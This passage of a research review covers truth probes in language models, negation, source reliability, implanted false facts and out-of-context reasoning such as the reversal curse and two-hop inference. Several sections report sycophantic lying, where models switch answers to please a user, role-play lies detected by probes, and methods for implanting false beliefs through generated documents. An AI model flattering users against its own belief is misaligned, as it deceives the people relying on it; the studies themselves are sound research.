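The rule "city and country go together" would give these same verdicts. For sentences like these, t × p is +1 exactly when the sentence pairs a city with its own country, so the polarity-sensitive direction tracks that pairing, while the general direction tracks truth.

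A probe trained only on plain sentences could learn to use either of the two. These sentences all have p = +1, so their score is t(a + b), and a probe with a = 1 and b = 2 fits them as well as one with a = 3 and b = 0. To classify negated sentences correctly too, a probe needs both a + b and a − b to be positive, so a must be larger than the absolute value of b. Training on both kinds of sentence pushes it towards such a solution.

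Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from the general direction and a second direction that distinguishes plain from negated sentences. It correctly classified 94 percent of sentences on topics it had not trained on, though an ordinary probe trained on the same mixture did just as well. Neither had trained on sentences that joined two claims with "and" or "or". On those, the classifier scored 75 percent and the ordinary probe 70 percent.

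They also tested it on replies that Llama 3 8B wrote in role-play scenarios, for example as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. The classifier separated 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for the ordinary probe. The result is promising, but the test was small and one of the researchers had labelled the replies by hand.

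When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the representations, a new probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities, so the model also had cues specific to that topic. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, although a single scale from −1 to +1 assumes they are.

Vicidomini found the same reversal in a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. A direction calculated from plain sentences had an AUC of 0.98 on other plain sentences but 0.08 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUC of 0.95 on negated sentences.

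How well true and false statements could be separated also depended on what the model knew, since a model cannot be expected to represent the truth of claims it knows nothing about. A single direction separated them with an AUC of 0.94 for common facts but 0.79 for a harder collection. When Vicidomini gave the model the beginnings of 200 sentences from the harder collection, it completed only 32 percent of them correctly.

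### Depth and difficulty

Bürger and colleagues studied a single layer, and Poulis and colleagues found that the result depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain sentences had an AUC close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on negated sentences too.

The balance between the two directions changed across layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about 33 percent, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Plausibly, the model first computes whether the city and country go together and only later combines the result with "not".

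Probes also generalised poorly from simple lists to harder sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on sentences of this form reached an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of only two cities, which a model can judge by comparing two facts without counting, reached just 0.57 on the longer lists.

A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, also worked on simple facts about cities, with an average AUC of 0.96 at layer 25. It did much worse on sums with two operations. The direction the probe found therefore seems to be shared between some very different subjects, but it can fail within a subject when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. The harder sentences were also longer, which may explain some of the drop, and the models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger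 models may do better.

The wording of the prompt also affects the probe's direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each simple factual sentence, the direction was almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question.

### From false sentences to lies

A more demanding test is whether one direction covers different kinds of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected five kinds of statement: truths by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and descriptions of ethical behaviour. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

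The probes failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. The researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions without any information about the user, and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again with an invented biography added, such as that of a user with a doctorate in mathematics who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie and paired it with a case in which the model kept its original answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUC of only about 0.55 on these pairs.

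The probes did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this test, the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracked honesty in this sense should score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, which suggests they tracked neither consistently.

A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality, including a fully general one that probes trained on narrow data miss. The plain Paris sentences showed the same problem on a smaller scale. But Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the general direction may only be a combination of specific ones, created by training the probe.

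Some evidence supports that reading. When the researchers added specific directions to a smaller model's internal activity, most of these directions increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions. Adding the general direction reduced that preference. Both effects were small, changing the odds of the right answer against a wrong one by less than 10 percent on average.

Whether a probe transfers also depends on how much the representations vary along its direction. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), is −0.98. But if the first number in the representations has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of only 0.0001, the two probes will give nearly the same results. Weighting each number by its variance raises their similarity to +0.98. A measure of this kind, used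 by Ying and colleagues, accounted for 98 percent of the differences in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for cosine similarity.

Training a model to be an assistant seems to make it represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes for the other kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this training and 0.62 after. The researchers suggest this change might help explain why assistants flatter more than the models they are built from, though the experiment did not test whether one causes the other.

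### Do answers follow the representation?

Sycophantic answers show that a model can give the right answer when asked neutrally and a different one to please a user. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for cases where a model's answer did not match its internal representation even though no user was pressing for a falsehood. He studied six base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the assistants that developers had made from them. He asked each model whether negated sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true or false, using 748 pairs with one true and one false sentence in each, and measured how strongly the model preferred "True" to "False" as the next word.

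The table shows how often a true sentence would score higher than a false one, calculated from Laubrock's results for two models before and after supervised fine-tuning.

| | OLMo 2, before | OLMo 2, after | Apertus, before | Apertus, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe trained on plain sentences | 18% | 69% | 16% | 98% |
| The model's own answers | 71% | 99% | 27% | 100% |

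Both base models output "False" for almost every sentence, so their scores reflect only how strongly they favoured that answer. The strength of this preference varied in the right direction more often than not for OLMo 2, but usually in the wrong direction for Apertus. Fine-tuning corrected both. Two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, already ranked the negated sentences almost perfectly, so not every base model has this gap.

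Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of negated sentences but did not use it. The perfect probes are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Among negated sentences, p is always −1, so the score is t(a − b), which is perfect even if a = 0 and b = −1. A probe could therefore be perfect even if the model represented only whether the city and country went together, because the probe would learn to reverse the answer. The probes trained on plain sentences mostly got negated ones backwards in both base models, which fits this explanation. A probe trained on plain and negated sentences together would be a better test.

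Laubrock also traced where the improvement arose by copying internal activity from each fine-tuned model into its base model. In OLMo 2, copying the activity at the negated sentence, at layer 12, produced 82 percent of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the sentence. In Apertus, copying the activity at the negated sentence never produced more than 23 percent, but copying it at the words after the sentence, where the model forms its answer, produced 96 percent at layer 10. "Represented but misread" therefore describes Apertus better than OLMo 2.

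Plain sentences about a variety of facts left much less to correct. The OLMo 2 base model's answers ranked true sentences above false ones about 90 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a probe. The main limit here was which facts the model had learned.

Fine-tuning can also make answers less accurate. Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes could distinguish the two, but the models' answers were often near or below chance, and on average became less accurate after full training as assistants. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but Laubrock found no requests to judge who had written a text.

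He then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on ordinary conversations mixed with about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles. The model ranked new articles almost perfectly, but on short chat messages it scored the AI-written text higher in only about 34 percent of pairs, compared with 51 percent without the added judgements. It seems to have learned what AI-written news looks like, and those features meant something different in chats. Examples can teach a model to answer from information it already has, but the model may still learn to use the wrong variable.

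### Learning from sources that proved reliable

Representing truth and answering from it both concern text a model is reading, whereas training on new text changes the model itself. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a source's record of reliability affects how much a model learns from it.

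In one experiment, researchers gave famous people random aliases. In a definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "xyz" was the alias for Cleopatra and "qwerty" was a tag that represented the source. In the first stage of fine-tuning, a model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on definitions and on questions and answers about the aliases. For one tag, the answers always fitted the definition. If "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". For a second tag, the answers never fitted, so an alias defined as Socrates might have answers describing someone who had lived in the UK. The definitions and questions were in separate documents, and both tags were meaningless strings, so the model could learn which source to trust only from the training data.

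The second stage used only new definitions, some with each tag. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and counted answers as correct if they fitted the definitions. The model did better on aliases introduced with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest an explanation based on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how much an error would grow if each weight increased slightly. Training on a definition with gradient g changes the weights by −ηg, where η is a small constant. If a question about the same alias has gradient q, its error then changes by about

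−η(g₁q₁ + g₂q₂ + … + g_nq_n).

The more closely the two gradients point in the same direction, the more the definition improves the answer. The researchers measured this alignment after the first stage of training alone and found that it was stronger for new definitions with the reliable tag. The first stage had apparently prepared the model to learn more from definitions with that tag before it saw any new ones. The cause of the alignment is still unclear.

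When the researchers used a third tag that the model had never seen, it was better at naming the people behind those aliases than behind aliases with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, but it suggests that the model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one. However, the model did better with the reliable tag when the researchers combined the two stages.

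The model also learned to rely on the tags too much. In another version, 95 percent of the definitions with the reliable tag were right, and 95 percent of those with the unreliable tag were wrong. The model absorbed the wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than the right ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had seen questions and answers that contradicted the wrong definitions.

### Learning from text that says a claim is false

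Language models can learn false claims as true even from documents that flag them as false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that belief in such claims was 88.6 percent after training on flagged documents, compared with 92.4 percent after training on documents without the flags. This difference is small, given that a warning that a claim is false should be even more informative than a source's record.

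The usual training objective is a likely explanation. A document about an invented sporting victory may open with a warning that the story is false and then mention the winner many times. Linking the athlete with the victory can help a model predict those later words, whether or not the story is true, and the model can learn to predict the warning separately. The rules "this athlete won" and "documents with this warning say that this athlete won" both fit the training text, so training on it need not lead the model to use the second rule when someone later asks who won.

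Placing "not" inside a sentence changes the claim itself, so we might expect it to work better than a warning elsewhere. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried something close to this by replacing their random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipping the first stage. The model learned the "is" statements better when tested with direct questions about the aliases, but not when tested with questions about attributes, such as the country where the person had lived. This was a side experiment with very short statements, but it suggests that even a "not" next to the name does not fully stop a model from making the association.

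*Believe It or Not* (2025) offers further evidence that content matters more than signs of credibility. The researchers fine-tuned a model on generated documents that supported false facts, and used another model to revise the documents in different ways. Belief in the false facts increased substantially when the documents agreed more closely with one another and supported those facts more directly. The documents' realism and the standing of the people and institutions making the claims mattered much less. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat.

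### The same information in a prompt

Models handle "not" much better when they read it in a prompt than when they learn from it in training. When Laubrock put negated sentences in a prompt, the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus ranked them almost perfectly. A model that absorbs a claim from training text that denies it may therefore still understand the denial when it reads the same words before answering. Reading a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and the denial is still available when the model answers. After training, the model has to rely on whatever the changes to its weights have preserved.

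But a prompt does not guarantee that a model will give a source the right weight. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt named the answer a predictor had chosen and stated how often the predictor was right. A predictor that is right 25 percent of the time does no better than guessing, so its choice carries no information. If the predictor is never right, its choice should be ruled out. Both models still moved towards the predictor's answer in both cases.

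They also responded more strongly to a predictor with 1 percent accuracy than to one with 5 percent. If a predictor's wrong choices are spread evenly over the other three options, then by Bayes' rule a choice from the 1 percent predictor should divide the odds of that answer by 33, and one from the 5 percent predictor by about 6. The worse predictor should therefore move a model further away from the answer the predictor chose.

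Telling a model to ignore a source does not always work. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models two sources and told them to leave the untrustworthy one out of their summaries. When the reliable source was Reuters, the other source still influenced 43 percent of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

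*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models did not change their answers more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. The correlation between a source's reliability and its influence was 0.03, compared with 0.07 for its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at distinguishing true claims from false ones, but no better at telling which sources were reliable.

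Part of the problem was that models misjudged the sources. When they had to rate each source first, a source's influence had a correlation of 0.46 with their ratings but only 0.09 with its actual reliability. The design may also make models look less discerning than they are. The models had only a user's word that a source had made the claim, and a sensible reader might discount that whichever source the user named.

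### Do the two training results conflict?

A model can learn less from definitions with an unreliable tag and still learn a lot from a document that labels its own claims as false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the difference between two sources, not whether the model rejected either of them. Their model partly absorbed definitions from the unreliable source even in the first stage, when doing so made its answers worse. Flagging claims as false also had an effect in the expected direction, lowering belief from 92.4 to 88.6 percent. Both results are compatible with a learner that mainly absorbs associations and adjusts the amount slightly according to the markers around them.

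The experiments also differed in how much training rewarded the models for using those markers. In the first stage of the alias experiment, about 1,000 people had definitions with the unreliable tag, and relying on a definition led to errors on the questions about that person. When the researchers made each tag right only half the time, the model stopped distinguishing between the tags. A document that only states that its claims are false provides no such feedback. The model may have learned what "false" means in earlier training, but that knowledge does not necessarily control how its weights change.

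One way to test this explanation would be to train a model on flagged claims and on questions whose correct answers contradict them, then train it on new flagged claims without questions. If it absorbed fewer of the new claims than a model without that preparation, the missing feedback would be at least part of the explanation. If it absorbed as many, the random tags in the alias experiment must have worked for some other reason.

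### What would make truth govern learning?

To generalise by what is true, a learner would first need some way to judge a claim before or while learning from it. The small network built by Ravfogel and colleagues shows how a simple form of this judgement can arise. When the network read a subject and an attribute, it compared the attribute with the one it had stored for that subject. If the two matched, parts of their signals cancelled out, and if they didn't, the leftover signal lowered the network's confidence in its next prediction.

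This mechanism compares a claim with a stored fact, so it cannot check claims about subjects the network has never encountered. For new subjects, a learner has to rely on other evidence, such as how reliable the source is or whether the claim fits what it has learned about related things.

Ordinary text may also provide little incentive to make such judgements. In the network's artificial data, the two statements in a sequence were either both true or both unreliable. Knowing which kind of sequence it was reading could save the network as much as

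−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicted the second attribute, where ρ is the share of true sequences. The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99 percent are. A truth direction still emerged at 99 percent, so a small incentive can be enough for a network to represent truth. But the saving comes from predicting the next statement better, and it gives the network no reason to avoid storing a false one.

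The judgement would therefore also have to affect how the learner's weights change. Krasheninnikov and colleagues produced a weak version of this effect by penalising belief in an unreliable source. Developers could try the same with real text by following false claims with questions that a model gets wrong if it has believed the claims.

Even then, the learner would be tracking agreement with its other training data. In the alias experiment, the model learned to rely on the reliable tag because that tag's definitions matched the answers, which the model had no independent way to check. If most of the answers had come from a popular conspiracy theory, the model would have learned to rely on the tag whose definitions agreed with the theory.

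## Do language models work out what follows from what they learn?

Any claim a model learns, true or false, implies other claims. A model that learns that Raul lives in Paris could also conclude that he probably speaks French and pays in euros. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) calls this "out-of-context reasoning" when the reasoning appears nowhere in the text the model is reading or writing. For example, a model might have to immediately name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer "Camilo José Cela", it has to combine two facts inside the network: she was born in 1989, and Cela won that year. If it first writes "Taylor Swift was born in 1989", the year is in its text and it only has to recall the winner. This is in-context reasoning, as is answering from premises in the prompt.

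The Swift question requires deduction, because the answer follows from the two facts together. Out-of-context reasoning can also be inductive, when a model infers one hidden fact from many training examples. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains the alias experiment of Krasheninnikov and colleagues in a similar way, since a tag's reliability is a hypothesis that accounts for the answers in the training data.

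### The unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested induction by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on statements about places with names such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction between one of these places and a known city, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance puts the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second, from another known city, usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third picks one of them. Each distance was in a separate training example, so the model never received them together.

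The hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples each. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden place, so the model could not reuse the location of a nearby city. The researchers also added noise to the distances in case the model had memorised the real ones. Ten fine-tuned models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average when asked what a hidden place was. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57 percent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

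The models had not fully combined what they had learned. Their estimates of distances to other distant cities were wrong by 283 km on average, but they did worse on cities within 2,000 km, including the hidden city itself. Someone who had realised that City 50337 was Paris would know that its distance from Paris was zero. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than those in training.

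The experiment was one of five:

| Training examples | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances and directions to known cities | Which city it is | Named it 56% of the time |
| Single coin flips | How often the coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but usually leaned the right way |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 named functions | Each function's formula | Wrote most of the simple formulas |
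| Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | The value of each hidden number | 80% probability on the right value |

The coin task required the model to combine evidence from many flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave to each option after fine-tuning. This worked for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

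GPT-3.5 struggled with formulas that both multiplied and added. It could work out a function's input from its output, but it scored only 6 percentage points above the baseline when it had to apply one learned function to the result of another. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks the researchers gave it. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the five tasks on newer models. Later experiments have instead involved hidden facts about the model's own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned from examples to choose risky options and then, when asked, described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts how models can also infer a whole character from narrow examples, such as 19th-century bird names.

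GPT-3.5 may have succeeded with cities because it had already learned roughly how far Paris is from other places. Treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris would fit thousands of training examples with one change, whereas memorising the distances would take thousands of changes.

### Facts that run one way

Models often fail at a much simpler inference. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each description fitted only one person, so anyone who knows this fact also knows who directed the film. But according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the researchers gave a model the description, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

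*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces this to next-token prediction, which treats the probability of a text as a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Training on the sentence about Barrington therefore makes the model more likely to mention the film when given her name, but doesn't directly make it more likely to mention her when given the film.

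In principle, the model could still work out the director from what it has learned. Suppose it has learned the names of a thousand directors, all equally likely to have made the film, and gives the film's title a probability of 0.9 after Barrington's name and 0.0001 after each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Barrington directed it is 0.9/(0.9 + 999 × 0.0001), or 90 percent. But the model would have to compute the title's probability after each of the thousand names, and nothing in its training rewards it for doing so.

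Researchers can largely remove the reversal curse by changing the training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the backward version. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversed facts from almost zero to 50 percent by changing only the fine-tuning data. They regard this as evidence that such models can learn higher-level rules.

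Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, are more sceptical. They compared two training methods that hide parts of a text and make the model fill them in. Both worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the name. The models' representations also suggested that they had stored "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries. A model can therefore answer in both directions without having learned that the two sentences state the same fact.

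### Joining two facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models then had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 such pairs, training also included the combined question, answered both with and without written steps. The test used 243 other pairs.

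The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The order in which the network stores facts does not seem to explain this failure. A network computes in layers, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. If facts ended up in random layers, the order would be right about half the time and accuracy should be around 50 percent. Forcing the facts into the right order did not help.

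The models could join facts in easier conditions. They did better than chance when both facts were in the same training document, though they could then have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing. They also succeeded sometimes when they had learned one of the facts before fine-tuning. In one test, Llama 3 8B learned an invented person's favourite programming language and then had to say who created that language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the new facts more than 99 percent of the time and the old ones about 65 percent of the time. It answered about 20 percent of the combined questions correctly, compared with the roughly 64 percent expected if it had always joined the facts it recalled.

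Balesni and colleagues suggested that learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" prepares the network to output "Hay", but not to use Hay to look up another fact. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found good evidence for a version of this. In a typical case, a model learns that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, then has to name her country's head of state. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 54 percent of the same questions about the original facts.

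Shi measured the distance between the model's representation at the end of the phrase describing her country and its representation of the new country, relative to the size of the new country's representation. In layer 24 of 28, the typical squared distance rose from 0.70 before fine-tuning to 0.79 afterwards. The model had learned to name Japan when asked for her country, but the phrase "her country" did not come to represent Japan.

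Shi then added two terms to the usual training loss:

loss = L_text + w(L_read + L_keep), with L_read = |h − e|² / |e|².

Here h is the representation of the phrase and e is the original model's representation of the new country in a neutral sentence. L_keep penalises changes to other people's countries, and w sets the strength of both terms. With this loss, the distance fell to 0.16 and accuracy rose to 71 percent, higher than for the original facts. Two other models reached 62 and 63 percent. Qwen2.5 still lost some of what it had known about other subjects, keeping only 66 percent of facts of the same kind, compared with 42 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. The method also requires the model to know the linking country already, which it did not in the case of Russ and Hay.

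Larger models have become better at combining facts from their original training. Around the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. He chose questions whose answers models were unlikely to have memorised and did not let the models write out any steps.

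| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model scored at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no useful information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute, and adding them raised Gemini's score on two facts from 46 to 60 percent. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, so there is a small chance that it did some reasoning he could not see. Newer models have since replaced all three.

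Language models seem to need a lot of training to work out what follows from what they learn. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models trained from scratch had to work out one person's birth year from another's. Only those with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about half the questions right, and most smaller ones scored close to chance. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the large models' advantage.

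### One mechanism for sound and unsound conclusions

Models also draw conclusions that do not follow. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism produces both kinds of conclusion. Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It may conclude that Raul speaks French. If it learns instead that Alice programs in Java, it may conclude in the same way that Raul does too.

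A small calculation shows why the training might treat the two cases alike. In the one-layer transformer that Huang and colleagues analysed, two tables of weights multiplied together determine how strongly a name points to an answer. In this simplified version, 1 is a strong link and x is the link that training leaves open:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Huang and colleagues proved that training two separate tables favours a product with a small "nuclear norm", a measure that is low when a few patterns account for the whole table. For this table, the nuclear norm is

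√(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|).

It is 2.24 if x is 0 and falls to its lowest possible value, 2, if x is 1, so the training favours giving Raul the same link to French as Alice. If the researchers merge the two tables into one before training, the training instead favours a small sum of squares, 3 + x². This is lowest when x is 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language.

Replacing "French" with "Java" leaves every number the same, because the calculation doesn't represent whether living in Paris causes anything. The effect also needs few examples. With one person like Alice and four like Raul, the nuclear norm is lowest when each missing link is 0.5, which agrees with the general bound Huang and colleagues derived.

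They also fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. One set of facts linked cities to their real languages. Four other sets had arbitrary links, such as cities with the wrong languages or sports with kinds of music. For a fifth of the people, training included both facts, and for the rest only the first. The researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave each, with 0 as the top rank. The table shows the average rank of the answer that fitted the link.

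| Model | Real languages | Arbitrary links, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.00 | 0.19 to 1.64 |
| OLMo | 0.07 | 0.15 to 1.84 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.13 | 0.40 to 4.55 |
| Mistral | 0.00 | 1.15 to 2.10 |
| Llama 3 | 0.00 | 0.63 to 1.18 |

A model that had learned only which five answers were of the right kind would average 2. The models did better than that in 17 of the 20 tests with arbitrary links, so they had usually learned the link. The real languages are a weaker test of the mechanism, because the models had already learned which language people speak in Paris.

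Calling every conclusion from an arbitrary link a hallucination is also a little harsh, because if every Parisian in the training data programs in Java, that is some evidence that Raul does too. Russell's traveller faced the same choice when she met Giuseppe, and she needed to know that nationality usually determines language but not names. The calculation doesn't include this knowledge, so a model has to get it from the rest of its training. The better results for real languages suggest that earlier knowledge has some influence.

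### How far an implanted fact carries

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues tested whether a false fact affects a model's answers to questions that do not mention it. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 generated documents for each. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. A hotter oven might wear out sooner, so the false temperature should affect the budget.

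The implanted facts usually carried over to such questions. Stating a false fact persuasively in the prompt also worked, but models often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it for four turns. Models trained on the documents mostly kept their claims, even when told that their training had included something false. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made almost no difference. A method that directly edits individual associations in the network did badly throughout.

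More recent work has tried to make prompts more effective. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents that match facts listed in its prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still gave up the resulting beliefs when challenged repeatedly.

Trained-in facts were less secure when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as weakening with the cube of distance, not the square, used this law in physics problems and changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to find errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. An inverse-cube law would not allow stable orbits like the Earth's, so a model that worked out enough of the law's implications would have reached a contradiction with almost everything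 else it had learned about astronomy.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to look for differences inside the models. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted facts as true. Probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers point out that these probes may have detected traces of the training documents rather than disbelief.

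These results are good evidence that a false fact can influence a wide range of answers, but weaker evidence that the model worked out the consequences itself. The documents were based on a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, and that description already included some of the fact's implications. Varied documents also worked better than paraphrases of the description. In addition, a model asked for an estimate can write out its steps, so it may first recall the false temperature and then reason from it in context.

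### The same facts in a prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In a test on the invented celebrities from the reversal experiment, the model chose from four names. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to choose names it had learned to output in training. With the entire training set in the prompt, it was almost always right.

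The researchers also tested syllogisms made of nonsense words, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance here, perhaps because some valid conclusions resemble familiar word patterns. But such patterns are unreliable. For example, "some birds are pets" and "some pets are dogs" have a similar form, but no birds are dogs. Putting the statements in the prompt again gave much better results than fine-tuning.

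The difference was smaller when the facts belonged to a coherent body of knowledge. The researchers built one with 110 categories based on real animals and objects, but used invented words. After fine-tuning on it, the model could reverse some facts. For instance, if it had learned that birds include eagles, other facts such as "eagles have wings" might have helped it infer that eagles are birds. When training gave only a category's parent, such as "eagles are birds", the model did poorly at inferring the category's other properties, and a prompt helped very little.

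Putting a fact in the prompt probably helps with reversals because the model can find the film's title there and copy the name beside it, whether the title or the name comes first in the sentence. Fine-tuning, by contrast, mainly makes the trained outputs more likely after the trained inputs.

Fine-tuning sometimes works better than prompting. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning. However, Treutlein and colleagues did not let it write out any reasoning, and GPT-4 seemed to do better. Training may suit a task like estimating a location from thousands of noisy distances, because it can average over them, while a deduction from two sentences suits a prompt, which keeps both available.

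Lampinen and colleagues combined prompting and fine-tuning. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and to read the whole training set and write down what followed from each document. They then added the resulting text to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model reversed the celebrity facts about as well as it did when the facts were in its prompt, and it did better than with a prompt in many of the other tests. The added text contained no new information about the world, but it stated conclusions that had only been implicit in the data, so the model could recall them as facts. The researchers tested only one model, which is now old.

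### What implications require

Adding conclusions to the training data works only for conclusions that a person or model has already derived. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs, most of which imply nothing interesting, and there are even more chains of three or more facts. A learner that generalises over implications therefore needs a way to derive them when a question requires them.

Writing out intermediate steps helps with many questions, because the model can then read each conclusion it has reached. It helps less if the model cannot recall the fact it needs to start from. A model that can recall Barrington's film only when given her name cannot name the director when given the film, so it would have to list possible directors and check each one. The model needs to store facts so that later steps can use them, whichever part of the fact the question mentions.

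A learner must also distinguish links that support a conclusion from links that don't. If it extends every regularity, it will attribute both French and Java to Raul, but if it extends none, it will infer nothing about him from his address.

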